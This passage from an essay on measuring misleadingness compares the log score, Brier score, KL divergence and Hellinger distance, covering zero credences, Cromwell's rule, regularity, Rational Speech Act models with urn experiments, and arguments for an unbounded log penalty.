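| Listener's estimate of e | Misleadingness, log score | Misleadingness, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.390 |
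| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.730 |
| one in a million | 13.12 | 0.750 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.750 |

The facts and the speaker's false statement are the same in every row, and only the listener's trust in him changes. The penalty therefore measures her trust as much as the falsity of what he said.

Any measure based on belief should depend somewhat on trust, since a lie from a family doctor does more harm than the same lie from a stranger nobody believes. But on the log score, most of the penalty in the fourth row comes from the difference between 99% and 99.9999% trust in the speaker, which barely affects the Brier score.

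A little distrust limits the damage from a single message. P(m) is an average of the probabilities she gives the message in the different states, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If she thinks every speaker gets a yes-or-no question wrong at least one time in a thousand, the ratio in the formula is at most 999, and one message can raise her penalty by no more than about 6.9 nats, whatever she believed before.

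Several messages together can increase the penalty far more than one. Suppose ten websites carry the same false report, and the listener gives each an error rate of 0.01. If she treats them as independent, her credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to about 10⁻²⁰, and her penalty increases by 45 nats. If she knows that nine of them copied the first, it increases by only 3.91 nats. The other 41 nats come from her mistake about how the reports are related, which the publishers may not have caused.

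A zero also requires certainty about what the speaker said. Easwaran notes that ordinary Bayesian updating leaves a person with a credence of 1 in her evidence, and that some philosophers prefer a method by Richard Jeffrey for this reason. Jeffrey's method lets her remain unsure of the evidence by averaging over what it might have been. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker infallible, but a strong wind makes her only 95% sure that she heard "standing" and not "gone". Her credence that the bridge is gone becomes

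0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

and her loss is 2.30 nats instead of infinity.

### How much evidence a repair takes

The log score has a practical interpretation that makes its steep penalties less arbitrary. Someone with a credence of q in a truth has odds of q to 1 − q. Evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. To bring her back to even odds, the evidence must therefore amount to

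ln [(1 − q) / q]

Raising a credence of one in a million to one half takes a likelihood ratio of 999,999 to 1. That is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, which is why the drunk man needed twenty correct calls. The last column below gives the number of agreeing witnesses needed if the listener thinks each is right nine times in ten and that they err independently.

| Credence in the truth | Log loss | Evidence needed for even odds, in nats | Witnesses needed |
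|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 13.82 | 7 |
| 0 | infinite | no amount is enough | no number is enough |

The two middle columns differ by −ln(1 − q), which approaches zero as q does and grows as q rises. For example, someone with a credence of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 nats but needs no evidence to reach even odds.

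This interpretation helps explain the verdict on message B, which lowered a listener's credence from 0.01 to 0.0001. The message hardly changed what she would have said if asked, but correcting her now takes five witnesses instead of three.

However, misleadingness is not the same as the change in her log odds. If her credence in the truth falls from p to q, her log odds fall by

ln (p / q) + ln [(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

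Only the first term is misleadingness. The second depends on how much credence the falsehood has gained. When credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to one in a million, misleadingness is 13.1 nats and the change in log odds is 13.8. When it falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the figures are 4.6 and 9.2, so the evidence needed to return the listener to her original credence is twice the penalty. The log penalty is a good measure of that evidence only if she was undecided or doubtful to begin with.

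The quantity of evidence needed to correct a belief is also a poor guide to how hard that evidence is to get. A hiker whose credence that a bridge is missing is one in a million, when it is in fact missing, only has to walk to the river. If she thinks she would see an intact bridge as missing one time in ten million, one look gives her 16.1 nats of evidence. Evidence that strong may not exist against a false belief about a private conversation or a distant war. And if she thinks a witness is no more reliable than a coin toss, his testimony gives her no evidence. A message that persuades her to distrust everyone in the valley could therefore make her error much harder to correct, yet its misleadingness about the bridge would be zero because her credence wouldn't change.

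For a credence of zero, the infinite penalty accurately reflects how hard the error is to correct, at least for a listener who follows Bayes's theorem and had not also ruled out the new evidence. Lindley adds that a zero stops people from settling their disagreements. Two scientists can normally look for an experiment whose outcome they both think is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. If one of them is certain that the other's hypothesis is false, no experiment can settle the disagreement. But people who call themselves certain do sometimes change their minds, either because they had a little doubt all along or because they did as Lindley recommends and gave up the model that contained the zero. In both cases, an infinite penalty overstates how hard the error was to correct.

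### Whether anyone can avoid zeros

Lindley exempts logic from the rule. Most people would give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of pi being a 7, but a long and accurate calculation can settle it, and then a credence of 0 or 1 is fine. But people make mistakes in calculations. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes an argument by David Christensen about a person who has never made an error in balancing her chequebook. Her record doesn't entitle her to be certain that she has made none this time. By the same reasoning, somebody who has worked out the millionth digit should keep a small doubt about her own arithmetic.

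A stricter view is that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. Its supporters point out that a credence of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can produce in someone who starts in doubt. But the mathematics of probability needs both numbers. One of Lindley's basic rules is that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 given that she knows it, and the probabilities of all the exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. The stricter view is more plausible as advice about which credences to hold than as a change to the mathematics.

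Philosophers call a similar principle regularity. Its general form, given in Hájek's *Staying Regular?*, is that if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive. Easwaran takes "possible" to mean that the person herself has not ruled X out. The main difficulty arises when there are infinitely many possibilities. Greco describes a fair lottery in which any natural number may win. If every number has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough numbers will add up to more than 1. Easwaran's example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The vertical line through the centre lies inside a strip one hundredth as wide as the board, so the dart has less than one chance in a hundred of hitting the line. The same argument works for a thousandth, a millionth and so on, so no positive probability is small enough, even though the dart could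 hit the line.

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, instead of zero. Easwaran presents an argument by Timothy Williamson that this doesn't work. Suppose two fair coins are tossed every second forever, the first starting at second one and the other at second two. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin should have the same probability of always landing heads, because it too is tossed endlessly. After its opening toss, the first coin is tossed at exactly the same times as the second, so the probability that those later tosses all land heads should also be x. But the opening toss has an even chance of landing heads, so x is half the probability that the later tosses all do, which must therefore be 2x. If x equals 2x, then x is zero and can't be an infinitesimal.

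A supporter of infinitesimals can reply that starting a second later does change the probability. But *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* proves that regular probabilities can change when a set of outcomes is shifted or rotated, so they can't come from physical laws that treat all places and times alike.

Easwaran also answers the arguments for regularity, including one about betting. If a person's credence in a claim is zero, she should apparently think it fair to give away a ticket that obliges her to pay a dollar if the claim is true, even though she might lose by this and can't gain. Easwaran replies that a credence need not settle what she thinks of a bet whose expected value is exactly zero. She can refuse because she regards the loss as possible. On his view, a full description of her beliefs includes both her credences and a list of what she has ruled out, so a credence of zero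 need not mean "impossible".

The log score, however, depends only on the numerical credence. If the dart hits the line, everyone whose credence in that was zero gets an infinite loss, whether or not they had ruled it out. The same would be true of any other exact point, so even a perfect forecaster would get an infinite loss on every throw. Statisticians avoid this by applying the logarithm to the probability density. Replacing the zero credence with an infinitesimal one would not help, because minus the logarithm of an infinitesimal is larger than any ordinary number.

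The debate continues. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every assignment of probabilities gives some genuine possibility zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability or none at all. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four claims about credence and confidence, each with some appeal, can't all be true. But little of this affects the scoring of ordinary messages, because a message about a bridge or a dose of medicine concerns a few alternatives or a range of values. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that even scientists don't meet endless coin tosses in practice, and argues that classical probability can handle the zeros they do meet.

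Greco objects to regularity for a reason that applies to ordinary listeners and doesn't involve infinity. A person who gave positive credence to every coherent hypothesis would have to include countless hypotheses like the one that she is a brain in a vat, and updating them all would be too complicated for any human. Greco suggests that people first choose a small set of possibilities that suits the problem, then apply probabilities to it. On this view, whether they are open-minded depends on how well they choose the set.

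On this account, a harmless omission can produce a zero. The hiker may never have considered that a man at a trailhead might lie about a bridge for fun. If she considers no case in which someone would say that a missing bridge is standing, then hearing him say it takes her credence that the bridge is missing to zero, even though it is missing. She would reconsider as soon as somebody mentioned pranks, while a fanatic would dismiss the suggestion, but both have an infinite log loss. An evaluator who models a listener can introduce the same zero by leaving a possibility out of the model.

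### Advice to listeners and blame for speakers

Cromwell's rule is advice to believers, and the listener, not the speaker, assigns the zero that makes a message's penalty infinite. She sets P(m | t), her probability of hearing message m if t is true, before he speaks. Suppose two men tell the same lie, one to a listener who thinks he has one chance in a million of being wrong and the other to a listener who thinks he has none. The penalty is 13.1 nats for the first lie and infinite for the second, although the liars behaved identically and may not have known how much their listeners trusted them.

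Sometimes the speaker is responsible for the trust, as when a swindler spends years earning it. A speaker may also ask for trust directly. Suppose a listener with a credence of 0.5 would normally assign a speaker an error rate of 0.01, so the penalty for a false statement from him is 3.91 nats. He adds that he has checked the matter himself and can't be wrong, and she lowers her estimate to 0.0001. The penalty for the same false statement is now 8.52 nats. It seems fair to hold him responsible for the extra 4.61 nats, because his assurance produced them.

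An evaluator judges a message by the credences of a reference listener, who can be real or modelled. To separate the speaker's fault from the listener's credulity, the evaluator can choose a reference listener who obeys Cromwell's rule. If this listener always allows some chance that a speaker is wrong, no single message can cause an infinite penalty. The evaluator can apply the rule mechanically by clipping the listener's credences so that none falls below a chosen minimum. But the rule forbids only credences of zero, so the evaluator still has to choose how much doubt the listener keeps. In the worked example, keeping one chance in a million instead of one in a hundred more than triples the penalty, and the rule permits both.

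## False statements to a listener who takes words literally

The Rational Speech Act model, which linguists and psychologists use to explain how people choose and interpret words, starts from a "literal listener" who believes every sentence she hears. A false sentence reduces her credence in the truth to zero, so the model gives an infinite penalty to every false statement, including small exaggerations.

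### How the model works

*Investigating the Language of Uncertainty* (Herbstritt, 2020) introduces the model with a guessing game. Its objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker knows which one is the target and may say "blue", "green", "circle" or "square" to help the listener find it.

The literal listener rules out every object that the word doesn't describe and keeps her relative credences in the others unchanged. If she starts with equal credences, she has credence 1/2 in each blue object after hearing "blue", and she is certain of the circle after hearing "circle".

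The speaker wants her credence in the true state t to be high, so the utility of a message m to him is

utility = ln L(t | m)

where L stands for the literal listener's credence. This is her log loss with the sign reversed. (Many versions also subtract a cost for long or awkward utterances.) He then chooses each message with a probability proportional to exp(λ × utility), where a higher λ means that he picks the best message more reliably. The table takes the blue circle as the target and sets λ to 1.

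| Word | Literal listener's credence in the blue circle | Utility | Chance that the speaker says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| blue | 1/2 | −0.69 | 1/3 |
| green | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |
| square | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

The model's last step adds a pragmatic listener, who uses Bayes's theorem to infer what such a speaker probably meant. If she hears "blue", she assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available.

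Often the speaker doesn't know the true state and has only credences P. His utility is then minus the KL divergence from P to the literal listener's credences:

utility = −D(P‖L)

Franke's *More on the speaker's utility function* shows that choosing a message to maximize expected log utility is equivalent to choosing one to minimize D(P‖L). The speaker's expected log utility differs from −D(P‖L) only by a quantity that depends on his own credences. That quantity is the same for every message, so it doesn't affect his choice.

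### Truthfulness without a separate rule

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow maxims. Under the maxim of Quality, they avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, and under the maxim of Quantity, they are informative. Franke points out that the log utility produces versions of both. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the speaker never says anything false if he has something true to say, whatever the value of λ. Among true messages, he prefers those that rule out more. A theorist therefore needs no extra rule against lying and doesn't have to decide how to weigh truth against information.

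The difficulty comes when a speaker is uncertain, because the KL divergence is infinite if a message rules out any state the speaker considers even slightly possible. Linglib's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, part of the documentation for a software library of linguistic models, gives the example of a speaker who is 95% sure that a ball will be red. He can't say that it will "certainly" be red, and couldn't even if he were 99.99% sure, because under the model he can assert only what he is completely sure of.

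Grice's maxim requires only adequate evidence, so the model's norm is much stricter than the one it is meant to explain. It is also stricter than ordinary speech. Herbstritt and Franke (2016) observe in *Definitely maybe and possibly even probably* that a chance of about 97% seems enough for people to say "certainly", even if the word is literally true only at 100%.

### The urn experiments

Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, tested how people use such words when they have seen only part of the evidence. The participants, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read about a cooperative game with an urn of ten red and blue balls. One player draws some of the balls, looks at them and puts them back. He then draws another ball and, before looking at it, sends a message about its colour. The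 other player uses the message to guess what is in the urn.

The model requires an estimate of what a player believes after seeing a sample, so 104 recruits were first shown various samples and asked how likely each total number of red balls was, from zero to ten, with a separate slider for each. After three people's answers were dropped, the averages were close to what Bayes's theorem predicts. The clearest exception was a sample of eight red balls out of eight, after which people thought totals of eight and nine were more likely than the fitted model predicted.

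In the production experiment, 89 recruits played the sender. Each saw nine of fifteen possible samples and completed the sentence "The next ball will … be red" with "certainly", "probably", "possibly", "probably not" or "certainly not". Their choices depended on the amount of evidence as well as the proportion of red balls. After six reds in eight draws they reliably chose "probably", but after three in four they split almost equally between "probably" and "possibly".

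None of the fifteen samples showed ten red balls. If "certainly red" means that every ball is red, then anyone who chose it either wasn't sure it was true or knew it was false. People still chose it, and did so systematically. In the study's regression, each extra red ball in the sample multiplied the odds of "certainly" over "possibly" by about 2.8, and each extra draw that added no red ball divided them by about 1.5, so the odds were about 34 times higher after eight reds in eight draws than after two in two.

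In the interpretation experiment, 145 recruits played the receiver. They guessed how many red balls the urn held, how many balls the sender had drawn and how many of those were red. They associated "certainly" with ten red balls in the urn, "probably" with six or seven and "possibly" with five. Herbstritt's analysis of the same data finds that they thought a sender who said "possibly" had drawn about 1.2 fewer balls than one who said "certainly not". But each receiver gave only a single best guess, so the experiment can't show whether "certainly" lowered anyone's credence in nine red balls to zero.

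A Rational Speech Act model, fitted to the choices of both groups, treats each word as true if the share of red balls exceeds a cut-off estimated from the data. The estimated cut-offs were 0.25 for "possibly", 0.55 for "probably" and 0.95 for "certainly". As Linglib notes, with ten balls "certainly" is then true only if all ten are red. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the messages people sent, and at between 0.74 and 0.82 with the receivers' three kinds of guess. It also predicted the most popular message for fourteen of the fifteen samples. The messages it predicted were somewhat more cautious than those the recruits sent. For example, it predicted too few uses of "probably" when a sender had seen the whole urn and counted seven or eight red balls.

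### Why the authors gave up KL divergence

Herbstritt and Franke use a sample of three reds in four draws to explain why this model does not use the KL utility. A speaker who starts with equal credence in every possible urn should now be 82% sure that most of the balls are red. But a listener who takes "probably" literally rules out urns with three, four or five red balls, which have the other 18% of the speaker's credence. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, and a model with the KL utility predicts that the speaker will never say "probably". Herbstritt and Franke find this counterintuitive, and about half of the recruits who saw that sample did say "probably".

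The KL version gives false sentences zero probability because their log penalty is infinite. If a participant uses one anyway, the model's log loss on the data is also infinite, so a theorist who fits models by likelihood has to reject the model.

The authors replaced KL divergence with Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√P(s) − √Q(s))²]

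When each set of probabilities adds up to 1, this simplifies to

H(P, Q) = √[1 − Σ √(P(s) × Q(s))]

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. H ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no state in common.

Take a sender who has drawn eight balls, all red. If he started with equal credence in every urn, he now gives 45/55 to ten red balls, 9/55 to nine and 1/55 to eight, and he is 98% sure that the next ball will be red. "Certainly" leaves the literal listener with a credence of 1 in ten red balls. The KL divergence is infinite because she gives nothing to eight or nine. For the Hellinger distance, only the state with ten red balls contributes to the sum:

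H = √[1 − √(45/55 × 1)]

H = √(1 − 0.905) = 0.31

The next table compares all five messages. "Probably" is true of urns with six or more red balls, and "possibly" is true of urns with at least one.

| Message | KL divergence | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| certainly | infinite | 0.31 |
| probably | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| possibly | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| probably not | infinite | 1 |
| certainly not | infinite | 1 |

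The best choice is "certainly" under Hellinger distance and "probably" under KL divergence. KL divergence also scores "certainly" and "certainly not" the same, although the sender thinks the first is very likely true and knows the second is false.

Because Hellinger distance limits the worst possible utility to −1, the speaker has some chance of choosing any message, including one he knows to be false. After three reds and a blue, both "certainly" and "certainly not" are false, but with λ at 5, close to the fitted value of 4.9, the model gives each a probability of about 3%. This may help the model fit the data, since real people sometimes click on the wrong option, but the model no longer contains a norm of truthfulness.

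Giving "certainly" a looser meaning, so that it is true whenever at least 95% of the balls are red, does not prevent infinite KL divergence. The change makes no difference with ten balls. With a hundred, suppose the sender draws eighty balls and they are all red. If he again started with equal credence in every urn, the chance that fewer than 95 are red is about three in 100,000, which is enough to make the divergence infinite.

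### Vague words and the infinite penalty

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) treats the strictness of KL divergence as an advantage. It examines why people use vague expressions like "around 70" when precise ones are available. Suppose a guest is sure that between 40 and 100 people came to a party and thinks the number was probably near 70. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but conveys little about what he believes. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative, but it would be false if 85 people came. "Around 70" doesn't rule out 85, and it conveys that numbers close to 70 are more likely.

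In their model, "around n" means "within y of n", and the listener doesn't know y. Numbers close to n fit more values of y than distant ones do, so they gain credence. The formula is

P(k | around n) ∝ P(k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|)

For example, suppose the possible numbers run from 0 to 8, and the listener starts with equal credence in each number and in each value of y from 0 to 4. After she hears "around 4", her credence is 5/25 in 4 and falls steadily to 1/25 in each of 0 and 8, so it stays above zero for every number.

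Égré and colleagues consider a speaker who assigns probability 0.64 to the number 4, 0.16 each to 3 and 5, and 0.01 each to 1, 2, 6 and 7. They calculate the KL divergence for "around 4" and for "between 1 and 7", the narrowest interval he is certain contains the true number. The vague message, "around 4", has the lower divergence. The next table adds a narrower interval, which their calculation leaves out, and the Hellinger distances.

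| Message | Speaker's credence that it is false | KL divergence | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| around 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| between 1 and 7 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| between 3 and 5 | 0.04 | infinite | 0.28 |

Under Hellinger distance, the speaker would do best to say "between 3 and 5" and accept a 4% risk of being wrong, so the advantage of vagueness in this example depends on the infinite penalty. Égré and colleagues would have good reason to object to this measure, since they regard such a risk as a possible breach of the maxim of Quality.

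Their result also depends on the listener giving distant numbers at least a small probability. They cite experiments in which people, asked for the widest range that "around n" allows, gave a much narrower range than the model's. They reply that people probably leave out numbers whose probability is negligible but not zero. That is plausible, but it makes the result depend heavily on the difference between negligible and zero probability, which is very hard to observe. If listeners took "around 4" to mean at most two away from 4, it would exclude 1 and 7, and its KL divergence would be infinite too.

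### The sentence or the listener

Nobody in this literature thinks the literal listener is realistic. Herbstritt and Franke call her a "dummy agent" in their earlier paper, and Herbstritt says the listener has "no ambition to model any real agent". She gives the model the starting point it needs for speakers and listeners to reason about each other.

Under the log utility, the pragmatic listener assumes that speakers never say anything false, so she assigns zero probability to every state that the literal listener does. More rounds of reasoning don't help, because each new speaker avoids any statement that would mislead the previous listener.

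A listener with a more accurate idea of how people talk can hear the same sentence without being misled. Suppose she knows that the sender drew eight balls and always picks the message with the smallest Hellinger distance. He says "certainly" only if all eight were red, so she can work out what he saw. If she began with equal credence in every urn, she ends up with the same credences as his, including 0.16 for nine red balls. If the urn holds nine, the sentence is false, but her log loss still falls from 2.40 to 1.81, while the literal listener's rises to infinity.

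The infinite penalty in this model therefore indicates that a sentence is literally false, but poorly measures its effect on anyone's beliefs. "All ten balls are red" gets the same penalty whether nine are red or none are. An evaluator could record falsehood with a simple label, but to measure harm she needs to model a listener who allows for loose talk and error.

She also has to decide which question the listener is trying to answer. Franke mentions that later versions of the model relax the ban on falsehood by letting speakers care about only some features of the world. Suppose nine balls are red and the listener only wants to know whether most of them are. The listener becomes sure of the right answer even if she takes "certainly" literally, so her log loss on that question is zero.

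Hellinger distance doesn't solve the evaluator's problem either. When the truth is settled and the listener's credence in it is q, the distance is √(1 − √q), so a false sentence taken literally always gets the maximum of 1, however close to the truth it was. The measure is also not proper, since someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim expects a distance of 0.48 from the truth if she keeps that credence, but only 0.30 if she becomes certain of the claim. Herbstritt and Franke avoid this second problem because they measure the distance from the speaker's own credences, which is smallest when the listener comes to share them. Minimizing that distance and minimizing the expected distance from the truth lead to the same choice of message with KL divergence, but can lead to different choices with Hellinger distance.

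## Three arguments for leaving the penalty unbounded

Hellinger distance and the Brier score both have a maximum, but only the Brier score is proper. Defenders of the log score therefore need a reason other than propriety to prefer a measure with no maximum. They have appealed to the nature of accuracy, the way evidence accumulates, and what happens to people who bet on their beliefs.

### Only the credence in the truth counts

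One argument appeals to locality. A scoring rule is local if the loss depends only on a person's credence in the true state, not on how she divides the rest among the false ones.

1. A person's inaccuracy depends only on her credence in the truth.
2. A measure of inaccuracy must be strictly proper.
3. With three or more possible states, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that is local.
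4. The log score has no upper limit.
5. So inaccuracy has no upper limit.

Premise 3 is a theorem. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to mark multiple-choice tests in which students state probabilities, and proved the theorem for losses that vary smoothly with credence. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, give the exact form that a proper local rule must take. If q is the credence in the true state t, then

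loss = a(t) − k ln q

where k is positive and a(t) is a fixed amount for each state. Neither constant affects comparisons between messages. Misleadingness subtracts one loss from another in the same true state, so a(t) cancels, and k only changes the unit.

McCutcheon gives a short proof. Let f be the loss as a function of the credence in the truth. Someone with credences p₁, p₂ and p₃ expects the following loss from holding q₁, q₂ and q₃ instead:

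p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃)

If the rule is strictly proper, this is lowest when each q equals the matching p. Near a minimum, tiny changes make almost no difference. Moving a tiny amount of credence from the second state to the first changes the expected loss at the rate p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂), which must therefore be zero:

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

The third state can take up whatever credence is left, so the equation holds for any two positive credences that add up to less than 1. This means x f′(x) has the same value for every x between 0 and 1. That value is negative because the loss falls as credence in the truth rises. Writing it as −k gives f′(x) = −k/x. If the loss is zero when credence in the truth is 1, then f(x) = −k ln x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

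A local version of the Brier score illustrates the theorem. It gives a loss of (1 − q)², where q is the credence in the true state, and ignores the other states. Someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a loss of 0.400 if she keeps them, but only 0.387 if she moves to 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032. This version isn't proper, because she can lower her expected loss by exaggerating the differences between her credences. The full Brier score avoids this by also penalizing the way she spreads credence over the false states.

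Shuford and colleagues assumed that the rule was smooth, which left open whether a local rule with sudden jumps could be strictly proper and bounded. McCutcheon assumes only that the loss always falls as credence in the truth rises and that certainty of the truth carries zero loss. He proves that a strictly proper local rule for three or more states must then be smooth. A strictly proper rule for three or more states can therefore be bounded only if it is not local. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on training language models, lists several non-local rules, including a family of power scores that includes the Brier score.

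The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which McCutcheon defends with an experiment. Somebody tosses a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, the experiment ends. If it lands tails, he rolls a die that may also be biased. Amy and Beatrice have the following credences.

| | Heads | Tails, then a six | Tails, then another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Beatrice | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

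The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, even though they agreed about the coin and disagreed only about the die, which nobody rolled. Amy can fairly complain that nothing has shown her view of the die to be wrong. On the log score, both have a loss of 0.36.

Suppose one student assigns probability 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to a single wrong answer, while another assigns 0.52 to the right answer and 0.16 to each of three wrong ones. Their Brier losses are 0.320 and 0.307, so the first student could complain that someone less sure of the right answer got a better mark. Bickel found that cases like this would have occurred on all 15 questions in all five years of the Stanford exams, and would have affected 28% of the class on one question.

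With continuous quantities, the reversals can be far more extreme. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares a forecaster who expects a value near −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one who expects a value near 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the value turns out to be −4.5. The first forecaster gave it a probability density about 36 billion times as high as the second did. The continuous version of the Brier score still gives the second a better score, because it penalizes the first for its narrower forecast.

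### When locality fails

If a message concerns a single claim, the theorem doesn't apply. The one falsehood gets all the credence that the truth doesn't, so every rule is local. The proof fails because, without a third state to take up the remaining credence, it relates f′(p) only to f′(1 − p). Shuford and colleagues describe a way to generate a practically endless supply of strictly proper rules for two states. Such rules can even have jumps. McCutcheon takes the Brier loss for a single claim and adds 1 if the credence in the truth is between 1/3 and 2/3, or 3 if it is lower. This rule is strictly proper and never exceeds 4.

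A defender of the log score can fill this gap by adding the premise that splitting a falsehood in two doesn't change how inaccurate anybody is. The footbridge is gone, so the hiker's one false possibility is that it is standing. We could split this into "standing and wet" and "standing and dry". If only her credence in the truth counts, her loss should be the same either way. The question with three states requires the log score, so the question with two does as well. Somebody who accepts premise 1 would find it hard to reject the extra premise, but the hiker's case gives somebody who doubts premise 1 no reason to accept it.

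James Joyce once defended a principle that conflicts with premise 1. He held that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Beatrice's credences are halfway between Amy's and a set that swaps Amy's last two figures, so Joyce's principle makes Beatrice more accurate than Amy when the coin lands heads. His reason was that if a change in belief doesn't improve accuracy, going the same distance further in the same direction shouldn't improve it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Patrick Maher's reply that this reason doesn't rule out ties. The reason supports only a weaker principle, that the halfway set must be at least as accurate as the other two. The log score satisfies the weaker principle, because it gives all three sets the same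 loss.

A more serious objection, familiar from the example of the lost object, is that people also act on their beliefs about false possibilities. The searcher had a credence of 1/3 in north, the right direction, and 2/3 in south. Suppose a second searcher also has 1/3 in north, but 2/9 in each of the other three directions. Both have a log loss of 1.10, yet the first walks south and the second walks north. Amy's defence would excuse the first searcher too, because finding the object in the north doesn't test her belief about how likely it is to be in the south if it isn't in the north. But that belief sent her the wrong way. McCutcheon's example is persuasive partly because nobody needs an opinion about a die that stays on the table.

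The distance between a falsehood and the truth can also matter. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two forecasters who give the same probability to the number of goals later scored in a football match. They get the same log score even though they spread the rest of their probability differently. If a patient should take 10 milligrams of a drug, believing the dose is 11 is much less dangerous than believing it is 100. The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference either, since it treats all false states alike.

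The ranked probability score does take distance into account. For each number k, it compares the forecaster's probability of at most k goals with 1 if that turns out true and 0 if not, and adds up the squared differences. Suppose a match has two goals. One forecaster gave probability 1/4 each to 0, 1, 3 and 4 goals, and another gave 1/4 each to 2, 3, 5 and 6. The first has a ranked probability loss of 0.625 and the second has 1.125, although the first gave no probability to two goals. Du uses a similar pair of two-humped forecasts to criticize the continuous version of this score. But the first forecaster's possibilities are 1.5 goals from the truth on average and the second's are 2 goals away, so for some purposes the ranking is right.

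Du concedes that locality alone doesn't show which kind of rule is better. Locality also comes in degrees. Dawid and colleagues study rules in which the loss depends on the credences in the true state and its neighbours, and they find many proper rules besides the log score. If every state counts as a neighbour of every other, the Brier score qualifies too. The argument therefore needs the strictest form of locality. That form suits a test of whether somebody picked out the truth, but it is doubtful as a claim about all the ways a belief can be wrong.

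### Evidence adds up

Another argument for the log score starts from series of predictions.

1. A person's loss over a series of events should be the same whether we score the events one at a time or all together.
2. The difference between two people's losses should match the strength of the evidence for relying on one of them and not the other.
3. Only the log score has both properties.
4. Evidence against somebody's predictions can be unlimited.
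5. So the loss must be unlimited too.

The strength of evidence in premise 2 is a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between two forecasters treated as rival hypotheses. It equals the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave.

Suppose it rains on both Monday and Tuesday. Each forecaster gave a probability of rain for Monday and, after seeing it rain that day, another for Tuesday.

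| | Monday | Tuesday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's credence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second forecaster's credence | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| First forecaster's log loss | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Second forecaster's log loss | 0.92 | 2.30 | 3.22 |
| Difference | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Bayes factor | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The credences multiply across the two days, so the log losses add. Each difference in the table is the logarithm of the Bayes factor below it. Someone who initially thought the forecasters equally likely to be right should now have a credence of 10/11 in the first. If the second had given Tuesday's rain a probability of zero, the Bayes factor and the difference in log loss would both have been infinite, because the rain would have refuted the second forecaster completely.

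The same identity holds for a series of any length. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) applies it to language models, which predict a text one piece at a time. A model's expected extra log loss over a reference predictor is the sum of the expected extra losses at each step.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) recommends comparing predictive methods by adding up any proper score over a series. The log score is distinctive because its total doesn't depend on how we divide the series. The Brier score lacks this property, as McCutcheon shows with the forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. When it rained in both, her losses for the two cities added up to 0.484. If we instead ask first whether the two cities will have the same weather, and then, once she has learned that they did, whether it rained in New York, her total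 is 0.471. A rival who gave rain 1/2 in New York and 0.52 in Tokyo has a total of 0.480 by either method, so who wins depends on which questions we ask.

A similar problem arises when we change the units. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, then converts both into forecasts of wind power, which varies with the cube of the speed. For the same observed wind speed of 11.7, the continuous version of the ranked probability score favors one forecast on speed and the other on power. The difference between their log losses is the same in both cases.

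The Brier score can also be impractical for long series. McCutcheon points out that scoring his 64-player tournament as one question under the Brier score requires a credence in each of the 2⁶³ possible sets of results. The log score needs only the 63 credences for the matches that took place.

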